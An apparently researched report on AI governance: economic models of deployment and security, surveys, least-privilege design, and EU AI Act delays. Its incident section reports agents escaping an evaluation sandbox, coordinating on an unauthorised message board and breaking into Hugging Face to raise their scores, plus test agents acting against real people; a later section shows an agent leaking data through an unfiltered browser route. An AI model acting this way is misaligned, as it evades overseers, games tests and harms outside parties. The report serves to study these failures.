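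If the contractor gives the better agent the same job, the contractor's losses fall by 90%, so in this case a stronger model under unchanged governance is safer. Losses rise only when the contractor also lets the agent handle more payments and larger sums. In the last column, the clerk misses 20% of errors instead of 10%, which doubles the loss. The clerk may miss more errors because the agent's mistakes have become harder to recognise.

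So expected harm rises when wider authority and higher stakes outweigh the fall in the failure rate, or when failures become harder to catch. This is narrower than the original conclusion, and it gives the contractor a choice. It can take the better model without widening its authority until the checks have improved. (The table leaves out what the wider job would earn, which is the reason a firm might not wait.)

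An average can also hide a rare disaster. An average loss of $10,000 a month might mean one moderate mistake every month or a $1.2 million mistake every ten years. The contractor could absorb the small losses, but the large one might put it out of business.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI calls this the most severe activity of its kind that it has found from its models. The main public accounts are OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out the METR investigation.

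To measure how well its models could attack software, OpenAI ran them as agents in a sandbox meant to keep them away from the internet and OpenAI's other systems. OpenAI says it had disabled certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' true capabilities. The agents tried to cheat. They found a way out of the sandbox and inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test. Although nobody had told them to target the company, they broke in and took information that raised their scores, as Booth (2026) describes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*.

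About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately shared information on a message board OpenAI had not authorised. Around 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased internal model that OpenAI described as highly persistent, according to Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*.

OpenAI had several chances to stop them. The dates below come from Booth and from Jackson and Ford.

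| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | After an automated alert, another team finds activity linked to the test and the board |
| 5 July | The message board has an outage, which leads OpenAI to open a security incident |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an unusually automated attack |
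| About 18 July | OpenAI works out what has been happening |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

OpenAI lacked **monitoring** where it most needed it. An OpenAI employee told Booth, on condition of anonymity, that the company carefully monitored agents on its internal coding platform but did not by default monitor models under evaluation, which ran on a separate system. After the incident, OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the guardrails in its public products would have detected it as unsafe. If the company's own assessment is right, it already had a suitable control but had not applied it to the tests in which it deliberately let its models show their most dangerous abilities.

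Containment was also weaker than it appeared. OpenAI described the environment as highly isolated, but the agents could connect to an internal service for downloading approved software. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute who used to audit systems in nuclear plants, told Booth that this connection left the environment not truly sealed. Nuclear plants, by contrast, often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet.

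**The response** was late. Different people at OpenAI saw signs of trouble on three occasions over about six weeks, but nobody connected them in time. After the intrusion, the company took another week to understand it. By then Hugging Face had announced the attack, and had gone to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI's plan after the incident includes a more centralised process for handling such warnings.

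OpenAI chose to disclose the incident, although the law did not require it to. California and New York have passed laws requiring large AI companies to report critical safety incidents, but according to Booth, these apply only to incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. This incident fell below the threshold because the immediate consequences for Hugging Face were limited.

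The incident also complicates the first premise. The agents obtained access to the internet and Hugging Face themselves, without any manager granting it. A system that is good at breaking into computers may be able to reach more than its official permissions allow.

The timeline is evidence that better governance would have helped here. Although its sandbox had already failed, OpenAI had about six weeks after the first warning to stop the tests. Some people think that no sandbox would have been enough, and they may be right about the strongest models. The anonymous employee said that it is "impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Booth that people should prepare for a world in which even best practice in containment doesn't work.

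The evidence has important limits. Jackson and Ford report that the three outside researchers had six days to examine well over a thousand long transcripts. The researchers relied heavily on OpenAI's own model Sol to read them, although Sol had taken part in the incident. OpenAI did not give them access to the unreleased model, and it let them examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excludes the earliest warnings. The outline of events is well supported, but outsiders know much less about why the agents behaved as they did and who at OpenAI knew what.

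OpenAI has since deactivated and quarantined the unreleased model. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for a time. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, by November it was monitoring its models across most internal and external uses, including every internal use that involves tools, and had restricted their internet access. These are the company's own statements. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that laboratories moved quickly to tighten restrictions after the summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect a loss of control still lags behind the models' capabilities.

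AISI, a specialist public body, had a similar failure. In August, it reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, beyond the task it had set them. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, to match the tools an attacker would have. AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered how it designs tests. It resumed most of the work about two months after reporting the incident, as described in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI doesn't sell AI models, so commercial pressure can't fully explain such gaps.

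### The strike on a school in Minab

The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026, and one strike killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab. Some press reports blame the US military's use of AI, but its role in the deaths has not been established.

The military was using AI to help select targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

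Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision on a strike and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one.

The alleged causes would support the argument to different degrees. Even without AI, armed forces can bomb the wrong building because of an old map, and officers can ignore a colleague's warning. Over-reliance on AI would fit the argument more closely, since it would mean that people had trusted a system more than their checks justified. The causes could also have combined, if software turned an outdated record into a target faster than anyone could check it.

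The campaign's pace makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many people can review targets at once, and they may have prepared some long before. To judge whether human approval was a real safeguard, an investigator would need to know how long the person who approved this strike had, what information they saw and whether they could refuse.

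Minab is better evidence about accountability than about AI failure, which remains unproven. Almost nine months after the war began, the public still had no official explanation, and the head of the company that made the model had said he did not know whether it was involved. If the system did contribute, other users of similar tools have had no official findings to learn from.

### What companies report about themselves

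Serious incidents show that governance gaps exist, but not how common they are. Most available figures come from surveys of managers, and many of the firms that publish these surveys also sell help with closing the gaps.

In the Vanson Bourne survey, 87% of respondents said that their organisation needed a better way to approve, monitor and control AI. Pogorelec does not say who paid for the survey, but the only executive quoted runs Avanade, a technology consultancy. Few managers would say that their controls could not be improved, so the figure is also a poor measure of the size of the gap.

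Other answers are more informative because they are about events that had already happened. Among companies that had deployed or expanded AI quickly, 46% reported problems with security, privacy, regulation or compliance, and 25% reported a loss of visibility, control or agent permissions. Pogorelec gives no matching figures for companies that moved more slowly, so it is unclear from these numbers whether speed caused the problems.

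Of the respondents, 87% said their companies needed to authorise AI projects faster to stay competitive, and 91% of that group also said the process of approving and monitoring AI had to become more effective. This would make sense if many firms have both excess governance and a governance gap, with slow committees before launch and little checking afterwards. The problem may also depend on resources, since 90% of the companies with revenue below $5 billion said they needed a better approach, compared with 70% of the larger ones.

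EY (2026) similarly concluded in September, from a survey of senior AI executives, that autonomous AI is outpacing oversight. EY sells audit, assurance and technology-risk services, so it gains if executives believe their controls are inadequate. The conclusion may still be true, but a survey's sponsor chooses which questions to ask and which answers to put in the headline.

Self-reports are most credible when they are embarrassing, because an executive has little reason to invent a case of staff bypassing the rules. One manager at a Canadian healthcare company told the Vanson Bourne researchers that they had uploaded business information to an AI app while understanding the security implications. By contrast, an executive who reports that the firm has an AI policy is describing only its governance on paper.

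Surveys are least reliable on what managers can't see. If employees connect an agent to the company's email without telling anyone, the executive who fills in the questionnaire will leave it out. A firm with poor detection may therefore report fewer problems than one that looks for them carefully. The 25% who admitted losing track of their AI include only those who noticed, so the true share could be higher. To find out, someone would have to compare the managers' answers with the firms' access logs.

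## How weak governance changes the value of a stronger model

The building contractor could reduce its losses by giving a better agent the same job as the old one. But it will probably want to give the better agent more to do, since most of the extra income would come from that. Whether the upgrade is then profitable depends on how much damage a failure would do, which depends on the contractor's controls. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Sukwoong Choi, 2026) presents an economic model of a firm that foresees this danger when deciding whether to buy a stronger AI system and how much to use it. If its governance is weak, the firm may use the stronger system less than a weaker one, or not buy it at all.

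### What the firm decides

The firm in Choi's model chooses how widely to deploy AI, written α (alpha), and how much to spend on defending it, written d. It takes three other quantities as given:

- θ (theta) is the capability of the AI system.
- μ (mu) is the firm's readiness to benefit from AI, for example because it has standard procedures and experienced staff.
- λ (lambda) is the severity of the loss if attackers break in. Mature governance lowers it by keeping data in separate compartments, limiting permissions and containing intruders.

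Deployment is an index, not a percentage, so it can be greater than 1. The firm's profit is

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d.

The first term is the return from deploying AI, which is higher per unit of deployment when the system is more capable or the firm is better prepared to use it. The second term is the cost of reorganising work around AI, which grows faster than deployment.

The third term is the expected loss from breaches: the probability of a breach, α/(α + d), multiplied by the damage it would do, λαθ. The probability rises with deployment, which gives attackers more ways in, and falls with defence. A firm whose defence equals its deployment has a 50% chance of a breach. The damage rises with capability because Choi assumes that firms with lagging governance give stronger systems more access. The last term is the cost of defence.

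The firm should keep adding to its defence until one more dollar prevents only a dollar of expected loss. That happens when α + d = α√(λθ), which means

d = α(√(λθ) − 1).

If λθ is 1 or less, even the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of loss, and the firm spends nothing. Above 1, this level of defence reduces the probability of a breach to 1/√(λθ) and the expected loss to α√(λθ). Adding the defence bill gives a total security cost of α(2√(λθ) − 1). Profit is then

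(θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ))α − α²/2.

A little more deployment raises profit as long as α is smaller than the amount in brackets. The firm therefore expands until the two are equal, and its best level of deployment is

α* = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ).

Its profit at that point is half the square of α*.

### Why a better system can be worth less

Suppose two firms each have a readiness of 5 and can upgrade from a system with a capability of 1 to one with a capability of 4. They differ only in λ.

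| | Weak governance (λ = 4), old system | Weak governance (λ = 4), new system | Strong governance (λ = 1), old system | Strong governance (λ = 1), new system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best deployment | 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Spending on defence | 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Probability of a breach | 50% | 25% | 100% | 50% |
| Profit | 4.5 | 2 | 12.5 | 18 |

The upgrade leads the weakly governed firm to cut deployment from 3 to 2, and its profit falls by more than half even though it doubles its spending on defence. The other firm deploys more and earns more. (The 100% doesn't mean that a breach of the whole firm is certain. It means that the firm leaves the additional exposure from AI undefended, because defending it would cost more than it saved.)

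Each additional unit of capability θ always adds 1 to what a unit of deployment earns, and adds √(λ/θ) to its security cost. While θ is below λ, the security cost rises by more than the earnings, so deployment falls. The two effects cancel at θ = λ, and above that point the earnings grow faster and deployment rises again. The security cost grows more slowly at high capability because the firm responds to larger possible losses with more defence, which makes breaches rarer. If λ is 1 or less, deployment never falls as capability rises.

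Even after capability passes the turning point, the weakly governed firm would do better to keep its old system until capability reaches 9, when its deployment returns to 3 and its profit to the original level. Choi calls this the "sandboxing trap". The units of capability are arbitrary, so the figure of 9 does not mean that a real firm should wait for a ninefold improvement on some benchmark.

Better governance is also worth more to a firm with a stronger system. In the example, reducing λ from 4 to 1 adds 8 to profit with the old system and 16 with the new one. A firm about to upgrade therefore has more reason to improve its controls, and may gain more by doing so before the upgrade.

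### When other people bear the loss

So far the firm has paid for all the damage. But if an attacker takes over the contractor's agent and uses its email account to defraud the contractor's customers, the customers bear much of the loss.

Suppose the full loss corresponds to λ = 4 but the firm bears only a quarter of it, so it plans as if λ were 1. With the new system it deploys 6, but it would deploy 2 if it counted the full loss. The firm makes its profit of 18, but other people together lose 36 on average, so the combined result is 18 worse than if the firm had not used AI. These numbers are illustrative, not an estimate for any industry.

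Choi similarly treats harm to others as a multiple e of the firm's own loss, so the full loss is (1 + e)λ. In the illustration, e is 3. A public authority that could set both deployment and defence would choose a deployment of 2, as above. If it could limit only deployment, the firm would still choose its defence based only on its own losses. The best deployment would then be θ + μ + 1 − (2 + e)√(λθ), which is zero here, so the authority would have to ban a use that could be worthwhile with better defence.

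For this reason Choi treats limits on deployment as a fallback. Rules that require separated data, narrow permissions and containment would reduce the damage an intruder can do. A rule that firms must spend more on security might not, because a firm can buy more defence without reducing what an intruder can reach.

Governments can also make firms pay for more of the harm. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that when firms face almost no liability for unchecked AI failures, their spending on checking falls towards the minimum feasible level. Insurance requirements, legal enforcement and damage to a firm's reputation all push that spending up. In the illustration, full liability would cut the firm's deployment from 6 to 2 unless the firm also improved its governance.

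### What the calibration can show

To compare industries, Choi uses IBM's 2024 figures for the average cost of a data breach. The worldwide average of $4.88 million corresponds to λ = 1, and an industry whose breaches cost twice as much gets λ = 2. Choi sets both capability and readiness at 2, so every industry's deployment would be 4 without security risk. In the table, the upgrade raises capability from 0.5 to 2.

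| Industry | λ from 2024 costs | Best deployment | Worth upgrading? | λ from 2026 costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.71 | 2.62 | Yes | Not calculated |
| Industrial | 1.14 | 1.98 | Yes | 1.10 |
| Financial services | 1.25 | 1.84 | No | 1.26 |
| Healthcare | 2.00 | 1.00 | No | 1.33 |

The last column applies the same method to newer data. The worldwide average cost of a data breach is now $4.99 million, according to IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *The Average Cost of a Data Breach Rises to $5 Million* gives averages of $6.3 million in finance and $5.5 million in industry. *2026 CODB Industry Deck Healthcare* (2026), a summary of IBM's results, gives an average of $6.64 million in healthcare.

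With the new figure, healthcare's best deployment rises from 1.00 to about 1.74, but the upgrade still isn't worthwhile. Hospitals did not necessarily improve their governance that much in two years, because the averages cover whichever organisations had breaches in the period, and most of those breaches were not failures of AI governance.

The results also depend heavily on setting the average cost at λ = 1, which guarantees that deployment can fall at some level of capability in any industry with above-average costs. If healthcare's 2024 cost had been set to 1 instead, deployment could not fall in any industry in the table. Choi acknowledges that the thresholds depend on this choice and presents the numbers as an illustration of the model, not as estimates of firms' AI use.

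An industry average also hides large differences within a firm. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, notes that the same AI model creates different losses depending on the customer, the task and the assets involved. It proposes pricing the risk for each monitored task within a defined role. For the contractor, the price would be much higher for changing suppliers' bank details than for matching invoices.

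### Why firms leave part of the gap open

Choi argues that a firm may not close its governance gap completely, despite the value of better governance, because reorganisation becomes more expensive the further it goes. The first step might be to delete some unused logins, while later ones could require the firm to rebuild its accounts system and persuade departments to give up access they find convenient.

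In an extension of the model, reducing λ by an amount I costs kI²/2, where k measures how hard the firm is to reorganise. If k is 10, reducing λ from 4 to 1 would add 16 to the profit of the weakly governed firm with the new system, but would cost 45. The firm does best by reducing λ only to about 3.8, because any further reduction would cost more than it brought in. Choi calls the remaining gap "rational security debt".

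Some gaps are still too large from society's point of view. When other people bear part of the loss, the firm ignores their savings and stops improving governance too early. The size of k can also change. Choi suggests that subsidies or common standards for separating data could make improvements cheaper or set a minimum, and a firm that designs narrow permissions into a new system would avoid some of the cost of rebuilding an old one.

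### Does authority have to grow with capability?

The fall in deployment depends on the assumption that firms with lagging governance give stronger AI more authority. Choi makes this claim only about the firms the model covers, and notes that no dataset records how much authority firms give to systems of different capability. The Vanson Bourne survey gives some reason to doubt the assumption, since companies let simple automation software run alone about as often as chatbots.

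Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions with its models, including sessions in Claude Code, its programming agent. Between October 2025 and January 2026, Claude Code's longest uninterrupted stretches of work (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that capability was not the only cause.

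Users also seem to have given the agent more freedom as they gained experience. New users let it act without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they were still supervising it. Across Anthropic's wider business, people had some involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, which is closer to what Choi assumes.

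These findings come from one company, and they measure how independently an agent works, not how much it can access. For example, a programmer might leave an agent running for an hour in a folder that contains nothing valuable.

Firms can also change their controls as they give an agent more autonomy. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users were approving 97% of permission requests, which suggests that many approvals were habitual. The company changed the default so that the agent works without asking for each approval, and says this matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. It also says the change makes it more practical to leave its newer models running for hours. If these results hold up elsewhere, a stronger model can gain autonomy without weaker oversight.

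### Limiting access to the task

The principle of least privilege is the most direct way to separate a system's authority from its capability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines this principle for agents as giving a system only the access its current task needs, and changing that access as the task changes.

In Choi's model, stopping access from growing with capability has a large effect. The damage from a breach becomes λα instead of λαθ, and for λ above 1 the best deployment becomes θ + μ + 1 − 2√λ. The firm with λ = 4 then raises deployment from 3 to 6 after the upgrade, instead of cutting it to 2. If access grew only with the square root of capability, the firm would still raise deployment, to about 4.3.

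*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches a compatible result without assuming that stronger systems get more access. Its model compares the cost of reviewing an agent's action with the expected harm from leaving it unreviewed, and allows for errors that spread from one unreviewed action to the next. With the paper's setting for how errors spread, if the expected harm is 80% of the review cost, the agent should take only 8% of its actions without review. If tighter access cut the harm to 30% of the review cost, that share would rise to 78%. Once the harm exceeds the review cost, a person should review every action.

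Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary software. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that agents are valuable because they can work flexibly, which tempts developers to give them many tools and credentials from the start. Agents may also use more access than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of cases.

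Tighter limits can also stop legitimate work. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested permission limits on tasks from an invented company. Setting permissions task by task removed 84.4% of the risk-weighted exposure, compared with 27.9% for permissions based on an employee's role, but it also denied 21% of tasks a permission they needed. Choi's formula leaves out this drawback, so a deployment of 6 is optimistic.

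Even a careful review of each permission can miss dangerous combinations. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) notes that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still have the power to approve someone else's access. The contractor could bar its payments agent from the payroll files but leave it able to authorise a second agent to open them. A firm therefore has to limit what its agents can do together as well as individually.

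### What the model leaves out

The firm in Choi's model is cautious when its controls are weak. Many real firms appear less cautious. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, but only 49% can audit every action. Some of these firms may have little to lose from a breach, and others may be in situations that the model does not cover.

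Choi's model leaves out competition by having the firm decide alone. A real firm might adopt a system that lowers its profit because it would lose even more if only its rivals had it. Choi notes that such pressure could lead a whole industry to deploy too much. *The AI Security Zugzwang* (Alevizos, 2025) compares this dilemma to a chess position where every move makes things worse, since waiting carries strategic risks and rushing creates poorly understood vulnerabilities.

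Because the model uses averages, it also leaves out catastrophic losses. The weakly governed firm's expected loss of 8 with the new system is a one-in-four chance of losing 32. A firm that worried about surviving such a loss would deploy even less than the formula implies. But a company cannot lose more than it owns, and its owners may ignore any damage beyond the point of bankruptcy, so the possibility of a disaster could have little effect on some firms.

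The model also omits AI's effect on security. IBM found that companies using AI and automation in security had breach costs almost $2 million lower on average, although these companies may have been better run in other ways. If stronger AI improves a firm's defences, λ could fall as capability rises. But attackers also benefit from AI. IBM found that AI-enabled breaches cost about $6 million on average, roughly $1 million more than breaches overall.

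Finally, the firm in the model knows its own λ, but a real firm may underestimate it. Suppose a firm has to pay for all the damage itself and believes that λ is 1 when it is really 4. With the new system, it deploys 6, spends 6 on defence and expects a profit of 18, but on average it loses 18.

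## Governance that is too early or too heavy

After losing $50,000 to a forged invoice, the building contractor might overcorrect. It could sign a five-year agreement with its bank that bars AI agents from all payments, before anyone knows which payments they handle well. It could make a committee review every draft entry, even a $40 order of printer paper. Or it could install a filter that stops the agent from emailing payroll data, which the agent cannot open.

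All three are excess governance, but for different reasons. The bank agreement fixes a rule before people understand the technology, so the contractor would do better with a rule it can revise next year. The committee should review less because its work is out of proportion to the stakes. The filter guards against something the agent can't do, so the contractor can remove the filter unless it plans to give the agent payroll access soon.

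### Controls for abilities a system lacks

*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) argues that what an AI system can do rarely matches what its governance covers, because different people usually decide each. Some actions the system can take are ungoverned, which creates risk. Other actions are covered by policies even though the system cannot take them, and McCann calls such policies "theater".

In McCann's example, an agent can send email, query a database and browse the web, and a filter checks its outgoing emails for sensitive information. The agent finds sensitive data in the database, encodes it in a web address and opens that address in its browser. This sends the data outside the company, and the filter doesn't catch it because it checks only email. The filter also scans email subject lines for credit card numbers, although the agent has no access to credit card data.

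The check for card numbers may take few resources to run, but a manager who reads every month that no card numbers have leaked may wrongly conclude that the agent isn't leaking anything. McCann doubts that more filters would solve this, because each new one tends to cover some real actions and some imaginary ones. The paper has no measurements of how often that happens.

McCann's remedy is to send every action through one checkpoint. The agent can only submit a structured request, such as to open a web address or pay a supplier, and separate software carries it out or rejects it. McCann bases the argument on Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no algorithm can correctly determine for every possible program whether its behaviour will comply with a policy. A checkpoint avoids this problem because it checks one request at a time instead of predicting what a whole program will do.

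The theorem only rules out a monitor that judges every program correctly, but a firm may only need one that catches nearly all the violations its own agents commit. McCann, who works at a company called Mashin, accepts that layers of imperfect checks can be safe enough for many uses. A checkpoint alone would not stop the leak in the example. If the agent has permission to browse, a request to open a web address looks legitimate, so someone still has to decide which addresses to allow. McCann acknowledges that a checkpoint enforces a bad policy as reliably as a good one.

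A firm can use the comparison without rebuilding its software. The contractor could list every action its agent can take next to the controls that cover it. The list would show that no control covers changing a supplier's bank details, and that the payroll filter doesn't cover anything the agent can do. The contractor may still have a reason to keep the filter. McCann concedes that a policy with no matching ability may satisfy a regulator, signal an organisation's values or prepare for an expected ability.

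### Reviews that cost more than they save

Suppose a crude invoice reader drafts 1,000 entries a month and gets 50 of them wrong. The bookkeeper catches 45 of the errors, and each of the remaining five costs $20 to fix, so the firm loses $100 a month. A committee that reviewed every entry at $2 each would cost $2,000 a month, twenty times what it would save even if it caught every error. The contractor could expect to lose $10,000 a month after giving its better agent a wider job, so it might find $2,000 of extra review cheap.

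Surveys of managers rarely make this comparison, but they show that governance delays projects. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) describes a OneTrust and Sapio Research survey of 1,200 senior decision-makers at organisations with annual revenue of at least $100 million. In the previous year, 96% had seen governance requirements slow or complicate at least one AI initiative.

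That figure could be high even if governance delayed few projects. If a company ran 20 AI projects and each had an independent 15% chance of delay, the chance of at least one delay would be 96%. The figure also includes delays that did some good, such as when reviewers held back a dangerous system until someone fixed it. To show that governance was excessive, a survey would have to cover how long the delays lasted and what the reviewers found.

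OneTrust sells AI governance software, so it gains if executives decide that their present process is too slow. IBM also sells such software, but most executives in its survey reported the opposite problem. IBM and Oxford Economics questioned 2,000 senior technology executives between January and April 2026, and 77% said that AI adoption was outpacing governance at their organisation, while 70% said that business teams deployed AI faster than the IT department could track. Either result could help sell governance software, since customers might buy it because their governance is slow or missing.

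Heavy process can also create a governance gap. In an EY survey of 202 senior AI executives, 98% said their organisation had formal AI policies, but 47% said it had bypassed its own process for an urgent deployment. If the urgent projects are also the risky ones, organisations with a slow process may mainly review the systems that need it least. The survey doesn't show whether the urgent projects were riskier, or whether organisations reviewed them after deployment.

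### Do bans push staff to unapproved tools?

Employees who can't get an approved AI tool can often open an unapproved one on their phones. In the OneTrust survey, 33% of respondents said that staff had turned to unapproved AI because the official tools or procedures took too long to arrive. This is some evidence that slow approval encourages unapproved use, but it relies on executives' explanations of their employees' behavior and does not isolate the effect of an outright ban.

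In *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, Bello and Hastings (2026) study employees who use personal AI accounts for work, outside their employer's security systems. They reviewed 30 studies and framework documents, and report that a ban without a usable alternative tends to turn visible experiments into hidden use. They then built a model, published in September, to calculate how much risk remains at five levels of governance maturity, the lowest of which is a ban and nothing else.

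The model counts how many of seven families of technical control a firm uses. One family blocks attempts to paste confidential text into outside services, for example, and another restricts access to certain websites. The model starts from the share of risks that existing governance frameworks fail to cover in practice. Bello and Hastings assume that only a quarter of the frameworks' coverage on paper can be enforced on personal accounts. The remaining gap is then

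initial gap × (1 − 0.9 × share of the seven controls in use).

A firm at the third level uses three of the controls and closes 39% of the gap, while a firm at the top level uses all seven and closes 90%. A firm that only bans personal AI uses none of them, so its gap does not shrink under the formula.

The model's result that bans achieve almost nothing is therefore one of its assumptions. The result would be the same if every employee obeyed the ban. Bello and Hastings call the model directional, not empirical, and leave validation to later work. They also leave training and accountability out of the score because they had no sound way to quantify them. A firm that enforces its ban by blocking AI websites is a different case, because it has added one of the seven controls.

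Researchers could measure the effect of bans by comparing similar firms before and after one of them introduced a ban, using network records and anonymous staff interviews. The case for offering an approved tool alongside a ban is reasonable, but without such a study it rests mostly on managers' impressions.

### The AI Act's missing standards

European Union lawmakers set a date for a rule in the AI Act before the means of following it existed. The Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include systems used in sensitive areas such as schools, law enforcement and the management of workers, as well as safety components of regulated products. Providers of high-risk systems must manage their risks, assess whether each one conforms to the law and run a quality management system.

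The Act states these duties in general terms and leaves the technical detail to standards. If a firm follows a "harmonised standard" that the European Commission has reviewed and listed in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that the firm meets the duties that standard covers. A firm can comply without one, but it must then work out for itself what the law requires, and a regulator may disagree.

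The table draws mainly on European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, and on the amending law.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards by April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act, with most high-risk duties due to start in August 2026 |
| April 2025 | The standards bodies miss their deadline |
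| November 2025 | The Commission proposes a delay as part of its "digital omnibus", a package to simplify EU digital law |
| 27 July 2026 | The amending law takes effect, six days before the duties were due to start |
| October 2026 | The first harmonised standard appears |
| 2 December 2027 | The duties start for sensitive uses |
| 2 August 2028 | The duties start for AI in regulated products |

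The first standard, which covers quality management, arrived 41 months after the Commission's request. Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates the standard's entry into force to 14 October 2026. The Commission had extended its original deadline to August 2025, according to European Parliament Research, or August 2026, according to a working document from the Council of the EU. The other standards missed both dates and were still under development in October 2026.

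To go faster, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final vote on a standard if the earlier consultation went well, and to deal with any comments in the next version. They called this exceptional and temporary. Going faster can mean less scrutiny, and in November 2026 the EU's ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for more openness about how the standards are made (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

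Governments were late too. Member states had to designate national authorities by August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. In the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council cite both the missing standards and delays in setting up those authorities as reasons for the new dates.

Ignorance of the technology explains only part of this. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, which Parliament and the Council added later, so the Collingridge dilemma applied in that respect. But people already knew that software could treat job applicants unfairly. The EU mainly lacked standards and inspectors, and it had fixed the date without knowing when they would be ready.

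The Commission first proposed to link the deadlines for the AI Act's high-risk rules to the readiness of standards or guidance. Providers would have had six months to comply for sensitive uses and a year for regulated products after the Commission decided that adequate standards or guidance existed, according to CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. A fixed date lets firms plan and removes any advantage that companies might gain from slowing down the standards. But it can pass before the standards are ready, as the last one did, and as of December 2026 the next is only a year away.

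### Was the delay justified?

In the summer of 2025, chief executives of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Siemens and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause of the AI Act. Newswav's *Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act* reports that they wanted time for "reasonable implementation" and further simplification of the rules. They had an interest in lighter duties, but they also faced a practical problem. A company that built its compliance system in August 2026 might have had to rebuild it when the standards appeared, and in some countries it might have had no working authority to consult. EU data protection law still applies during the delay, so these systems aren't unregulated.

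Civil-society groups opposed any postponement. The *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), published by the digital rights network EDRi, rejected a pause before the Commission had proposed one. In EDRi's *Open Letter* (2026), 41 organisations and experts complained that the omnibus went far beyond the technical changes the Commission had described. The EU's data protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS (2026), took a middle position, supporting the aim of making the Act easier to implement but worrying that postponing the high-risk rules could weaken the protection of fundamental rights (eucrim, *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards*).

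The best argument against the delay is that the high-risk duties apply to a system released before the new dates only if its design later changes significantly. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the deadline can go on selling the same model without meeting the duties. Shadow AI Watch, citing an interview with Tech Policy Press, reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called this a loophole that rewards companies for releasing their riskier systems early. A 16-month delay can therefore affect people for much longer. For example, a system that screens job applicants could enter the market in November 2027 and stay outside the rules until its design changed significantly.

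By 2026 some delay was probably unavoidable, because the EU could not produce the standards in time. But lawmakers could have put a time limit on the exemption for private companies, as they did for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. Providers and users of those systems must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the systems are old. A similar deadline would have given private companies time to adapt without exempting old systems indefinitely.

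Another option would have been to keep the original date for duties that need no technical standard, although even these can depend on unfinished work. For example, companies must enter high-risk systems in an EU register before switching them on, but the register will not exist until the second half of 2027, according to Henning (2026), in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*.

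The amending law also dealt with problems other than timing. The Act had required every provider and deployer of AI to ensure that its staff were AI-literate. Lawmakers decided that such a strict duty did not suit all firms and burdened small ones, so firms now only have to take measures to support AI literacy. The data protection bodies warned against weakening the duty.

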